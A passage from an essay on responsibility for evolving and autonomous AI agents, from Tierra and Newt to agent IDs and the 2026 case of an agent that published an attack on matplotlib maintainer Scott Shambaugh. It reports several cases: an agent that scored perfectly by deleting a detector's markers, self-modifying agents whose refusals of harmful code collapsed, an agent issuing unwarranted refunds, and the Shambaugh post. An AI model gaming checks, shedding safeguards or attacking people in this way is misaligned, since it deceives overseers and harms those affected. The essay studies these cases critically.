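1. Each profile scored new articles by how closely they resembled it. Newt measured the match for each field, such as keywords or newsgroup, multiplied it by the importance of that field and added the results. If keywords counted for 0.8 and the newsgroup for 0.2, an article with a keyword match of 0.5 and a perfect newsgroup match of 1 scored (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.6.
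2. Newt showed the user the best articles, and the user marked them as good or bad.
3. Newt adjusted the profile that had found each marked article.
4. It also raised or lowered that profile's fitness, a measure of how well the profile had served the user.
5. To make a new generation, Newt deleted the least fit profiles and filled the gaps with variants of the fittest. It made variants by combining parts of two profiles or by altering one.

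Suppose a reader likes what her cricket and stock-market profiles find and dislikes what her film profile finds. Newt deletes the film profile and might combine the other two into one that looks for news about the business of cricket, even though she never asked for that profile and Sheth didn't write it. If she likes those articles as well, Newt keeps the new profile and makes variants of it.

In Sheth's experiments with Maes, evolution improved recall, the share of relevant articles that the system found. Learning from the user's marks improved precision, the share of selected articles that were relevant. Both results are unsurprising, because variation leads some profiles to search areas the user has not yet read, while learning fits each profile more closely to what the user has already marked.

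### Learning, rewriting and evolving

A learning agent changes its stored data but not the rules for using them. Maes's mail assistant and each of Newt's profiles in step 3 learned this way. An agent that rewrites itself also changes the rules, for instance by replacing some of its instructions or writing itself a new tool. An evolving population changes because some programs leave more copies than others, even if no single program changes during its lifetime.

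A system can combine these. Newt's profiles both learned and evolved, but no profile could alter the code that scored, deleted and bred them.

The difference affects what an investigator should look for after something goes wrong. She can examine what a learning agent learned from, and she can compare the old and new code of an agent that rewrites itself. For an evolved agent, she also needs a record of its ancestors and of the rule that determined which of them reproduced.

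### Tierra

In Newt, the user's marks determined which profiles survived. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted a system in which nobody chose what survived. He named the resulting system Tierra, and Levy (1992) described it in *Artificial life*.

On 3 January 1990 Ray started Tierra with one 80-instruction program that only copied itself. The copies shared a block of memory and took turns using the processor. Random errors altered some of them. Once the memory was 80% full, a routine that Ray called the reaper began deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though it deleted malfunctioning programs earlier. Shorter programs took less processor time to copy, so they tended to leave more copies.

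Programs of 79 instructions soon outnumbered the original. Ray then saw a growing number of programs with only 45 instructions, too few for a program to copy itself. They used the copying instructions of longer programs nearby, and he called them parasites. Later programs included longer ones that parasites could not use, parasites that got around this defence, and programs that diverted the parasites' processor time to their own copying. Other researchers had warned Ray that it would take years to get any evolution at all, but he said he never had to write another program after the first.

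Ray found that one evolved program contained a known optimisation technique in a form that "no human would use (unless very intoxicated)". He could still find out how such programs had arisen, because he recorded every birth and death and could go back to see which change had given a program its advantage. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, he could also repeat a run exactly to recover anything he had missed. Ray did not choose which programs survived, but he had chosen the settings that favoured small ones and could have changed them to favour large ones.

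### The proposed reserve and its safety case

Ray had first planned to run his programs directly on a real, isolated computer, labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over the disk drive and the serial port. Levy explained that, through carelessness or sabotage, the programs might still reach one of the university's shared computers and then the Internet, where the Morris worm had spread a year earlier. Unlike that worm, they would keep evolving, and selection would favour those that were hardest to remove, as DDT favours insects that are immune to it.

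The artificial life researchers Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer suggested that Ray instead use a virtual computer, a program that imitates a computer nobody has built. His organisms, as he called them, would consist of instructions that worked only on the virtual computer.

Five years later, in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) asked thousands of volunteers to run Tierra in the background on Internet-connected computers. The organisms could move among these machines. More processor time would be available wherever people were asleep. Ray hoped this would favour organisms that could find it, and so lead to much more complex programs. He thought their most obvious use would be as autonomous network agents.

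He gave four reasons for thinking the reserve safe:

- Organisms could run only on Tierra's virtual computer. To a real computer they were nothing but data.
- They could reach only the block of memory that a volunteer's copy of Tierra set aside, and only the addresses of other volunteers. According to the *Network Tierra FAQ*, Tierra replaced any other address that an organism produced with the closest one on the list of participants.
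- Tierra would put a hard limit on how much each organism could send. If traffic was still too heavy, it could charge organisms for using the network.
- Sun Microsystems, a computer company, had hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project.

Tierra itself did not spread. Each volunteer had to install it and could stop it at any time, so the reserve avoided the main moral objection to Cohen's viruses.

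Another advantage of the design is that the software enforcing the limits does not evolve, so no mutation in an organism can rewrite the rule about addresses. The organisms could get out only through a fault in Tierra or in the way a host handled their data.

Ray compared Tierra with a mail program, which safely carries messages from people whom nobody controls, because the messages are just data. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because data are harmless only if nothing at the receiving end executes them. Karnow described viruses that travelled as macros inside Microsoft Word documents. People had thought of documents as data too, but Word could run the macros. Few programs other than Tierra were likely to execute an organism's instructions, so the risk was small, but an outside reviewer should check that kind of assumption.

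A project can hire a reviewer without having passed a review. In *A network experiment*, Ray (1995) wrote that he had borrowed machines from several institutions so that Shimomura could experiment on a working network during a workshop. Shimomura did not want to do so then.

The people at that workshop did not consider escape a realistic danger. Shimomura was more concerned that an outsider might take over the reserve to run his own calculations, such as breaking codes. The researcher Manor Askenazi later looked for a way to do this, as Ray reported in *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra* (1996). Askenazi designed organisms that copied themselves fast enough to displace all the others and then killed themselves, leaving the memory free for his own programs. This failed because the suicidal behaviour evolved away before the takeover was complete.

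That failure protected the reserve, but it also suggests that a safeguard built into an evolving agent may not last. A mutant that has lost its instruction to stop will leave more copies than an agent that still obeys it. The message that stopped the Xerox worm worked only because every segment still responded to it. In an evolving population, the means of stopping a program has to be kept where mutations cannot affect it, as it was in Tierra.

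### What the network trials found

By the winter of 1996–97 Ray's team was testing Tierra on about 140 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe. The first organism had one part that made copies and another that compared machines and chose where to send the offspring. Evolution soon removed the second part, because organisms that sent their offspring to random machines did better.

On 14 February 1997 someone complained that Tierra was flooding the network with traffic, and the team went back to testing on its own machines. Some of the excess traffic came from a mutation that damaged an organism's check on the age of its information, so the organism kept requesting fresh information. The team first penalized such requests and eventually removed the instruction for making them. A large test that August still produced too much traffic, up to half of the total at some sites.

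In November 1997, the part of the digital organisms that compared machines survived a long period of evolution for the first time. Ray and Hart (1999) reported in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* that the organisms evolved various ways to find processor time. This was progress, but it fell far short of the explosion of complexity that Ray had hoped for.

The problem in the trials was congestion. Ray had expected this type of harm, and his proposal had promised limits to stop mutants from "spewing to the net". He could not have predicted which mutation would cause the congestion.

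Institutions had offered the machines for the trials, but the people who worked at them every day had not necessarily agreed. Two people asked the team to remove Tierra from their machines, although the team had seen no loss of performance. The team responded in part by making the program less noticeable. It also made Tierra pause for twenty minutes whenever someone touched the keyboard or mouse. The pause was considerate, but making the program less noticeable was a poor substitute for asking the people who used the machines.

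### Agents their owners no longer recognise

Karnow predicted that agents people relied on would likewise mutate constantly to accomplish their purposes and "might even become unrecognizable to their owners". He compared them with viruses that change their form to evade antivirus software. He also pointed out that a large program is a collection of small pieces, many of which other programs share, so it can be hard to say whether "the program" has changed.

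An owner may not be able to tell that an evolved program is hers, or she may recognize it but no longer know what it will do. Records can help with the first problem. Whether she can solve the second depends on how readable the program is. Newt had a window that displayed a profile's contents, so its user could see what had evolved. Ray, an expert on his own system, managed to examine only a small percentage of his more evolved organisms carefully.

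Karnow's worry is therefore realistic for any system that produces variants faster than people can read them, though he conceded that useful agents might not need to evolve in quite this way. An owner who notices that she no longer understands her agent has been warned, so if she leaves it running with access to her bank account, her ignorance is a reason to blame her more.

### "No one wrote this behaviour"

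Suppose an evolved ticket agent has come to reserve dozens of seats at once and release most of them later, which prevents other people from buying them. Its owner might argue:

1. A person is the author of a behaviour only if she wrote it or intended it.
2. Nobody wrote or intended this behaviour.
3. Therefore the behaviour has no author.
4. Nobody is responsible for a behaviour that has no author.
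5. Therefore nobody is responsible for this one.

The first three steps are acceptable if "author" has this narrow meaning. The fourth is false, because someone chose the environment in which the agents competed, the rule that determined which of them reproduced, and the time of release. If the rule rewarded agents for getting seats without regard to other buyers, then agents that hoarded seats unsurprisingly did well. Whoever wrote the rule created the conditions that favoured hoarding, even though she did not program the hoarding itself.

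A dog breeder is in a similar position. If she breeds from the most aggressive dogs in each litter and sells a puppy that grows up to maul someone, she can't excuse herself by saying that no one designed its aggression. She is also responsible for side effects that breeders know about, such as breathing difficulties in dogs with very flat faces.

Ray thought people could judge evolved software by its performance, as they judge guard dogs. The owner of a guard dog cannot check its neural circuits, but he can see whether it barks at strangers and is friendly to his family. Ray accepted that this method would not work for accounting, where the results have to be exact. It also doesn't work for rare situations, since a dog that has been friendly to everyone its owner has introduced may still bite the first child who pulls its tail.

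The comparison with a breeder fails in some respects. A breeder selects the parents, sees every litter and can draw on generations of experience with the species. Newt bred its profiles automatically, and in Tierra nobody selected for any particular behaviour. Ray wrote that breeders can improve maize but do not know how to breed algae into maize. The breeder is therefore a good model for someone who evolves an agent towards a definite goal, but a poor one for someone who starts an open-ended process to see what comes out.

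A gardener who plants an invasive species is closer to that second person. She did not design or breed the plant, but if it spreads and ruins her neighbour's garden, she is responsible for having planted it there, provided she knew or should have known that it spreads. If nobody had reason to suspect it would spread, she is probably not to blame.

This comparison also fails. The gardener can look the plant up because other people have grown it, but a newly evolved program has no history outside the system that produced it. An agent that keeps evolving after its release may also change within days, while the plant will stay much the same for years. Both differences make particular harms harder to predict, but they do not make the release more excusable, since a person who knows that she cannot predict what something will do has more reason to keep it contained.

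Unlike the plant, the organisms in Ray's reserve could run only on the computers of people who had agreed to host them. Ray also proposed that anyone who turned an organism into a product should first "neuter" it, so that it could no longer reproduce, and should run it where it could not mutate. A company that followed this advice would sell a fixed program that it had chosen and could test. It would then have much the same responsibility as any other software supplier, even though no programmer had written the code.

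### When thousands of people do the selecting

Only one person's marks shaped a Newt agent, and that person benefited if it improved and put up with it if it did not. In the ecosystem that Maes imagined, however, agents would survive and reproduce if they served any user, or even other agents.

Suppose a company offers a shopping agent to 10,000 customers and every week replaces the worst-rated versions with variants of the best-rated. Customers give high ratings to agents that find bargains, and the agents that get the best bargains are the ones that lie to sellers about competing offers. After a year, nearly every agent lies. No customer asked for this and most would disapprove, but each gave an honest rating to an agent that had saved them money.

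It would be unreasonable to blame a customer for this, because her rating made almost no difference, she could not see the other ratings, and she may not have known that ratings controlled which agents reproduced. A customer who knowingly rewarded her agent for lying is partly to blame, but only for a tiny contribution.

The company is in a different position. It chose to use ratings to decide which agents to copy, it alone could see how the whole population was changing, and it could have tested the agents for honesty before copying them. It also can't say that it only gave people what they wanted, because customers rated the price they paid, and the sellers, who were harmed by the lies, couldn't rate the agents. Anyone who designs a selection process that leaves out the people an agent can harm should expect some harm to them.

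This is a version of the problem of many hands, because many contributors each played a small part. It is easier than most versions because a single organisation decided how to combine the contributions.

### AI agents that change themselves

In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues applied selection to AI agents that write software. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is named partly after an older theoretical design for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang's team replaced the proof with a test. The system picks an agent from an archive and has it modify its own code, but not the language model it runs on. It then tries out the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works.

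The share of tasks that the best agent solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The researchers also tried to use the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on. Although nobody wrote that trick, people had written the measure and left it where an agent could tamper with it.

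In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harm from self-modification when nobody was attacking the agent. They use "evolution" broadly, for changes to an agent's model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). Much of this is learning or rewriting in the terms used above. The workflow experiment comes closest to selection, because the system tried different workflows and kept those that scored best.

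In one simulation, Shao and colleagues tested a customer-service agent that remembered past conversations and customers' ratings. They ran it for 100 rounds and checked its conduct every ten. It behaved steadily for 50 rounds. Then it gave a refund to a customer who had no good claim to one, and the customer rated it highly. By round 60 its conduct had collapsed, because that one rating had led it to associate refunds with high ratings. The customer can be blamed for an unreasonable request, but not for the later refunds, which resulted from someone's decision to let ratings guide the agent.

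Several of the other experiments had similar results:

| What changed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a coding agent | Refused requests for harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory of a coding agent | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow of a coding system | Refused requests for harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow of a coding system | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% |

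The workflow result is more instructive because the new workflow looked harmless, and someone reading it could easily have approved it. It produced three answers and chose one, tending to select more detailed answers. When the request was for malicious software, more detailed answers were more dangerous.

Agents also handled tools unsafely. When an agent wrote a tool for one task and reused it for a riskier one, an average of 65.5% of test cases ended unsafely across eight language models. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best of six models rejected the software only 7.28% of the time.

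Some of this evidence is artificial. In one experiment, the researchers wrote the agents' memories for 40 cases designed to make a bad shortcut look successful. In one case, an agent advised a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Such cases show that memory can mislead an agent, but not how often it does in ordinary use. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. Comparisons within each experiment are more reliable. In the 40 cases, for example, the same models never behaved unsafely when they had no memories.

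Simple remedies only partly solved the problem. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Asking an agent to assess the safety of outside software before adopting it raised one model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69%.

These results make it harder for a company to rely on the tests it ran before release, because an agent that keeps changing can lose the caution it showed in those tests, even if no one attacks it or edits its code. A company that lets its agents change in use therefore has to keep testing them and save earlier versions so that it can undo a change for the worse.

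## Ownership and the means of tracing an agent to a person

The owner of a changing agent should naturally be the one to test it and undo its bad changes, but it is not always clear who the owner is, because a program can belong to someone in several senses. Even when ownership is clear in principle, someone harmed by an agent over the Internet may be unable to find out whose it was.

### What makes an agent someone's

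An agent can be called someone's on at least five grounds: she wrote it, launched it, pays to run it, benefits from it or can stop it. The user of Maes's mail assistant met all of these except the first.

When people hire agents, these roles can fall to different parties. In their 2002 workshop paper *Some Issues on Agent Ownership*, Yip and Cunningham imagined a woman, Amy, who needs financial advice only once and so hires an agent from a company, EZ Financial Solutions. Suppose also that a software company, Alpha, wrote the agent, that it runs on EZ's computers, that Amy's employer pays the fee as a perk, and that Amy has told the agent to manage her mother's savings.

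| Ground | Who meets it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it | Alpha | Who could have prevented a fault in the code |
| Launched it | Amy | Who chose the task and gave the instructions |
| Pays for its running | Amy's employer | Who could cut off its funds |
| Benefits from it | Amy's mother | Who may have to give back a wrongful gain |
| Can stop it | EZ | Who can end harm that is still going on |

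If the agent floods a stock exchange with false orders, the exchange should call EZ first, because EZ can switch it off. But EZ isn't necessarily to blame for the orders, which may have come from Alpha's bad code or Amy's bad instructions. The mother has the weakest connection, since she may not know the agent exists. It is therefore more useful to ask who can fix a particular problem, or who is responsible for it, than to ask who owns the agent.

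Yip and Cunningham noted that copyright protects recorded code, which normally belongs to the programmer or their employer, but that the law of the time did not recognise ownership of a running copy. This hardly matters for ordinary software, because every copy behaves alike. But an agent that has spent a year learning Amy's preferences differs from every other copy and contains her personal information, so she has a reason unrelated to the code for wanting that copy.

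An owner may also die or lose interest while the agent keeps running. White's imaginary agent that orders a film and a pizza every Friday would continue after its owner, Mary, died, until her card stopped working or its permit expired. Her heirs might inherit it without knowing it existed, and it would be unfair to blame them before somebody told them. The marketplace's operator could stop the agent but would have no reason to suspect anything. If Mary had merely lost interest, she would still be responsible for the agent, because she knew it was running and could have stopped it. A registration that named a second contact would help if the owner died, and it might also help a host that wanted to remove one of Chess's immortal programs.

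### Telescript's authorities

Telescript had a built-in answer to the question of whose agent had arrived. Every agent and every place had an authority, the person or organisation in the physical world that it represented. White described how the system kept track of it:

1. Each agent carries a "telename", which consists of its authority and an identity that distinguishes it from the same authority's other agents.
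2. When the agent travels to a region that someone else runs, the region it is leaving must prove the agent's authority to the region it wants to enter. The second region may demand cryptographic proof, and it turns the agent away if the proof does not satisfy it.
3. Once the agent is inside, any place or agent that deals with it can read its telename with a single instruction.

The agent cannot withhold or falsify its authority. Agents can also check who owns the places they visit, so a shopping agent can refuse to enter the shop of someone its user distrusts.

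This lets a host such as a ticket shop admit only certain authorities, bill them, and turn away anyone whose agents have caused trouble before. The shop does not need to work out which of an authority's agents misbehaved, because the authority is responsible for all of them. Web robots, by contrast, identified themselves only by custom.

The drawback is that, in White's words, "Anonymity is precluded." A woman can compare the prices of pregnancy tests at several pharmacies without giving her name, but if she sends a Telescript agent, every pharmacy it enters can learn who she is. White counted personalised service among the advantages of authorities, but a florist who knows that a customer is rich can also charge that customer more.

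This loss is easier to justify when an agent spends money, changes records or publishes something, because those acts can harm people, who then need someone to turn to. It is harder to justify when an agent reads a public price list, which does little harm beyond using up the host's computing time, and a permit already limits that. Telescript applied the same rule to both kinds of act. However, an authority could be an organisation, so a company could send out agents for thousands of customers under its own name and keep the customers' names private, provided it was willing to answer for all the agents.

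Verifying an agent's authority also does not show whether the named person sent the agent, or who else has a claim to it. A thief who used Mary's computer could send out agents in her name, and the proof at the border would still be valid. In Amy's case, five people or companies have some claim to the agent, but the telename can hold only one authority.

### Mamdani and Pitt on the responsible owner

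Mamdani and Pitt (2000) asked in *Responsible agent behavior* who, as the owner, is legally responsible for what an agent does. They thought the question urgent because testing could not remove the need for an answer. An intelligent agent may have too many internal states for anyone to check them all. An agent with 60 on-or-off settings has 2<sup>60</sup> possible states, and testing a million of them every second would take more than 36,000 years. They wrote that the most anyone can conclude from watching such an agent is that it "has not exhibited noncompliant behavior yet".

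They inferred that the law must decide in advance who bears the consequences. They also held that communication between agents implies a contract between their owners, so each side needs to know that the other agent has an owner.

Yip and Cunningham recount that Mamdani and Pitt compared an agent to a car. The driver registers her ownership with a licensing authority, passes a test, buys insurance and has the car certified as roadworthy every year, but she doesn't need to understand the engine. The comparison helps separate functions that the word "owner" tends to blur. Registration identifies someone, insurance pays the victim, and inspection makes an accident less likely.

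The comparison with cars fails for copying, because a driver can't duplicate a car. A user who has bought one copy of an agent may be able to run fifty at once, so each running copy needs its own identifier, equivalent to a number plate.

The agent systems of the period fell far short of this. The FIPA standard, meant to let different companies' agents work together, included an optional "ownership" field in an agent's registration. In an example from Yip and Cunningham, the field contained "NoBody". Nothing checked the entry, so one person could make their agent look like someone else's.

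One response, described by Vitabile, Pilato and colleagues in *Agents Ownership Setting by User Fingerprints*, was to add a fingerprint reader to an agent platform so that someone with a stolen password could not launch agents in another person's name. The whole check took 2.59 seconds. It showed who had started the platform, but not whether an agent was still doing what that person wanted. The paper also defines an agent's owner as the person responsible for its actions. This definition is reasonable, but it makes ownership useless as evidence of who is responsible, because one has to decide who is responsible before naming the owner.

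### Karnow's Turing Registry

Karnow, who thought that courts could not sort out the causes of an accident among many agents, wanted to make sure that victims received money anyway. His Turing Registry takes its name from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. It would work in four steps:

1. **Certification.** A developer submits an agent for examination. The Registry asks, among other things, whether it contains a virus, how well it responds to remote instructions, how quickly it cancels itself after entering another network, and which decisions it can make alone.
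2. **Premium.** The Registry quotes a price that rises with the agent's intelligence, by which Karnow meant how reactive and creative it is and how many contexts it can handle. An agent able to interact with power grids would cost far more to insure than one that books hotels.
3. **Refusal.** The Registry puts a unique encrypted warranty in the agent. Airlines, hotels and other sites admit only agents that have one, so developers have to join if they want their agents to be of any use.
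4. **Compensation.** If an agent scrambles an airline's database, or blocks out five floors of a hotel at Christmas to be on the safe side, the Registry pays. It has to find that a certified agent was in fact involved, but it does not look for fault or for a proximate cause.

The Registry can calculate the premium like any other insurance price. Suppose one hotel-booking agent in 500 causes damage each year, with an average loss of $100,000. The expected annual loss per agent is $100,000 / 500 = $200, so the Registry has to charge somewhat more than that. If agents that control electricity supplies fail equally often but cause an average loss of $10 million, the expected loss per agent is $20,000.

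Karnow insisted that this differed from ordinary insurance. Ordinary policies exclude some causes of loss, such as the policyholder's wilful acts, so insurers and their customers end up in court over which cause was proximate. The Registry would avoid these disputes because it would not consider proximate cause.

A Telescript host knew whom an agent represented but had no guarantee that this person could pay. The Registry's gatekeepers, by contrast, would know that money was available to pay for harm an agent caused, but, as Karnow put it, they would "not care where the message came from". A victim who wants compensation is therefore better off with the Registry, though one who wants an explanation, or wants someone to stop, also needs the person's name.

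### What the Registry could not do

Karnow admitted that victims outside the system could still sue, as could a site owner whose computers were harmed by an agent designed to do damage. Sites might dispute what the Registry owed them, and developers whose agents failed certification might complain of a restraint of trade, but he thought these would be fairly ordinary contract disputes. He was less sure about harm outside the network, such as a blackout in the streets around an airport. The Registry would also have to decide how far to follow the consequences, from corrupted data to a fall in the share price of a radar parts maker, and it might cap what it paid for each agent or event.

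Karnow said little about who would set the premium, though he mentioned that the Registry might have competitors. If there is only one registry, whoever runs it can keep an agent off most of the network by quoting a price its developer can't pay. With several, developers will look for the cheapest, which may be the one that examines agents least carefully. Sites could guard against this by accepting only registries with a good record of paying claims, but a new registry would have no record.

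It would also have little to base its first prices on. Insurers price car insurance using data from millions of past accidents, and nobody had comparable figures for agents. Intelligence is a doubtful measure of risk, because a simple program with permission to delete a bank's records is more dangerous than a highly intelligent one that can only read the weather forecast. Some of Karnow's other criteria, such as how an agent responds to remote instructions, seem more useful.

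A developer who has paid a fixed premium may also take less care, because the Registry bears the loss. Motor insurers deal with this by charging more after an accident. The Registry could do the same, but only if it worked out which agent was at fault, and Karnow designed it to avoid that inquiry.

The hardest problem was keeping a changing agent certified. Karnow conceded that the code involved in a disaster might not be the code the Registry had examined, since agents would modify themselves and send pieces of themselves to other machines. He proposed tagging an agent's messages, since he thought that tagging the software itself, as ecologists tag wild animals, would not work. The Registry would certify only agents that attach an encrypted tag to everything they send, and hosts would ignore messages without one. He modelled this on biological viruses, which mutate but keep some stretches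 of their genetic sequence intact.

A tag shows that a message comes from a certified agent or one of its descendants, but not that the sender is still as safe as the agent that passed the examination. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent, which began to hand out refunds after one good rating, would have kept a valid tag. The annual inspection in Mamdani and Pitt's comparison is a better remedy, but a year is much too long for an agent that can change within days.

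### Programs as legal persons

Another way to make sure someone can pay is to let the program itself hold money and be sued. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether an artificial intelligence could serve as a trustee. Karnow outlined a scheme for electronic legal entities in 1994, but said in his paper on the Registry that the scheme did not solve the problem of tangled causes. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested in a resolution that some robots might become "electronic persons" with liability of their own.

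Legal personhood need not imply that a program is conscious or deserves rights, since companies are legal persons too. Yip and Cunningham gave two practical requirements for a legal entity: a well-defined way of making decisions and something of value to back its contracts. Software agents had neither, but Yip and Cunningham thought identifying the owner would supply both, because the owner could be shown to have delegated the decision and had assets to offer.

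In a much older arrangement, the agent held the assets. SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), by the technology lawyer Andrew Katz, pointed out that Roman slaves ran shops and banks although they were legally things and could own nothing. A master could let a slave use a fund called a *peculium*. Someone who made a contract with the slave could sue the master, even if the master had forbidden the deal, but only up to the value of the fund.

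Katz suggested giving software agents a similar fund. A register would record each agent's owner, the size of its fund and any possible claims already on the fund. If an agent has a fund of £10,000 and its existing deals could cost it £7,000, the next trader can see that only £3,000 is free. The owner of a registered agent would risk no more than the fund, except in cases such as fraud or dangerous goods that injure someone. The owner of an unregistered agent would be fully liable, which would give owners a reason to register their agents.

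The main objection to all such schemes is that they shield owners. Suppose an owner puts $1,000 into an agent that makes her $50,000 a year and then causes a loss of $1 million. If the agent alone is liable, she keeps her profits and the victims lose $999,000. This would be worse than the ownership without liability that Nissenbaum complained of, because the law would have approved it in advance. Requiring a minimum fund or insurance would reduce the problem, but the legislature would then face Karnow's difficulty of estimating the risk.

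The objection is weaker when people deal with an agent voluntarily, because a trader who can see that only £3,000 is available can refuse a larger deal. Someone whose computer the agent breaks into has no such choice, so there is little reason to limit what she can recover.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal person, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, intended to keep its owners legally accountable. Identifiable human beings would own it, but AIs would run it. It would act only through a digital certificate, so every contract and payment would be traceable to the owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

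They distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human being. "Thick" identity sorts the AIs themselves into stable agents with consistent goals, which they think the law needs because an AI may do harm without its owner's knowledge. Their case that A-corps would provide the second kind runs roughly as follows:

1. AIs need resources, above all computing power, to pursue any goal.
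2. An A-corp holds those resources, and only AIs with access to its certificate can use them.
3. The AIs in charge will therefore share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and A-corps that choose badly will run out of money and disappear.
4. A fine then takes resources from the AIs that control the A-corp, which gives them a reason to obey the law.

The second step holds only if AIs cannot get computing power in other ways, because a fine would do less to deter an AI that can steal computing power. The third step relies on selection, but an A-corp that does harm nobody notices will keep its money and may outlast a more honest competitor. Even if thick identity never develops, the certificate would still provide thin identity.

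### IDs, permissions and stakes

Recent proposals for tracing AI agents resemble Telescript's authorities but record more. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that makes it available). Such an identifier suits Amy's case better than a telename because it can link an action to several people.

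*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, for example a single chat session, much as every Boeing 747 has its own. Others could use the ID to look up information about that instance before dealing with it. In the proposal, IDs are most justified where a system could have a large effect, such as when it makes financial transactions or contacts real people. This resembles the distinction between acting and merely looking, which Telescript did not make.

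*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warned that attackers could steal IDs or use them to single out particular agents and their users. It also noted that a service that deals only with agents can easily require an ID, but one that also deals with people or ordinary programs may find this harder, because an agent without an ID can pass itself off as a person.

An ID identifies an agent's owner but doesn't show what the owner has allowed the agent to do. Authenticated delegation, which Tobin South and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds a checkable record of the user's permissions. It adapts Crispo and Christianson's signed token to the login systems that websites already use. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* described agent identities, instance IDs and user-set permissions with logs as at an early stage of development, and said it was too early to tell whether they would be effective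 or practical at scale.

By late 2026 companies had several technical systems for identifying agents and managing their access. Blycha and colleagues list OAuth 2.1, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password; SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities that other programs can check; and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which lets a company keep track of its agents. They argue that such systems can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave the permission had the right to. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes giving every AI identity a designated human owner, which would fill part of this gap inside organisations. The owner needs real power over the agent, or they will be blamed for actions they could not control.

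In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) made a more radical proposal that does without the human owner. Agents would create their own identities on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single organisation controls), hold their own money and put up some of it as a stake. An agent that caused damage would lose its stake, and one with a poor reputation would have to stake more. Xu compared this with making the human sponsor liable and with compulsory insurance, and recommended starting with sponsor liability and moving gradually to staking and compulsory insurance.

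The lower the chance of getting caught, the larger the stake has to be. If an agent can gain *G* by cheating and will lose its stake *S* with probability *p*, the stake deters it only if *p* × *S* > *G*. For a gain of $2,000 and a one-in-four chance of detection, the stake must exceed $8,000. Stakes of that size are practical for small trades but not for an agent that could cause a $10 million accident. Someone also has to decide whether the agent caused the damage, and Xu acknowledged that a blockchain cannot reliably verify events in the physical world.

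Reputation is a poor substitute for money because an agent in Xu's system can issue itself a new identity at any time. An agent with a ruined reputation can therefore start again under a new name, losing whatever trust it had built up. People whom an agent might harm have good reason to prefer sponsor liability, since sponsors would keep tight control of their agents to avoid having to pay. Xu objected to sponsor liability because of that tight control.

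### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an agent whose owner was unknown caused the kind of trouble these schemes are meant to deal with. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) reported that a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun submitted a small change to the library, and that after Shambaugh closed the request, the agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking him. The project required a human to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners.

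For days nobody admitted to owning the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his own site, Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. With a volunteer's help, he reconstructed its activity on GitHub and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the post attacking him eight hours into that period. The nonstop activity was good evidence that a program was at work, but it did not show who had started it. Shambaugh called for rules on identifying agents, on operators' liability and on tracing ownership.

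The operator then came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh, the agent ran on OpenClaw, the same software as Ash, and had its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it in advance, and called the project a social experiment. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

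Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. The agent's personality file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but nothing plainly malicious. The agent could edit the file, so it may have written some of those lines itself.

Even on the first of these possibilities, the operator has a good deal to answer for. Most of the grounds of ownership that were scattered in Amy's case apply here to one person, the operator. Other people wrote OpenClaw and trained the models, but the operator launched the agent, kept it running and could stop it. The operator may not have foreseen the attack, but after learning of the complaints, the operator told the agent only to "act more professional" and, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the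 AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also noted, left it running for six days after the post appeared. The operator could have switched the agent off, although the agent had published a comment arguing that an operator can do little to correct an autonomous agent except add a note to its instructions. The agent's GitHub account became inactive after Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down.

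The case also illustrates Blycha and colleagues' point about technical identity. The GitHub account was genuine and the agent had permission to use it, so checking its login would have revealed nothing wrong. Telescript would have refused entry to an agent with no authority behind it, but GitHub serves both people and programs and could not easily tell which was using the account. A stake might have partly compensated Shambaugh without revealing the owner's name, if people could have agreed on how much the damage to his reputation was worth.

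Anonymity also had some value here. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. A register that kept operators' names private and released them only to a court would have let him hold the operator accountable without exposing them to harassment. But it would work only if operators registered truthfully, and this operator, who had made sure that no AI company could see all of the agent's work, might not have done so.

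## Customs and community rules as a source of accountability

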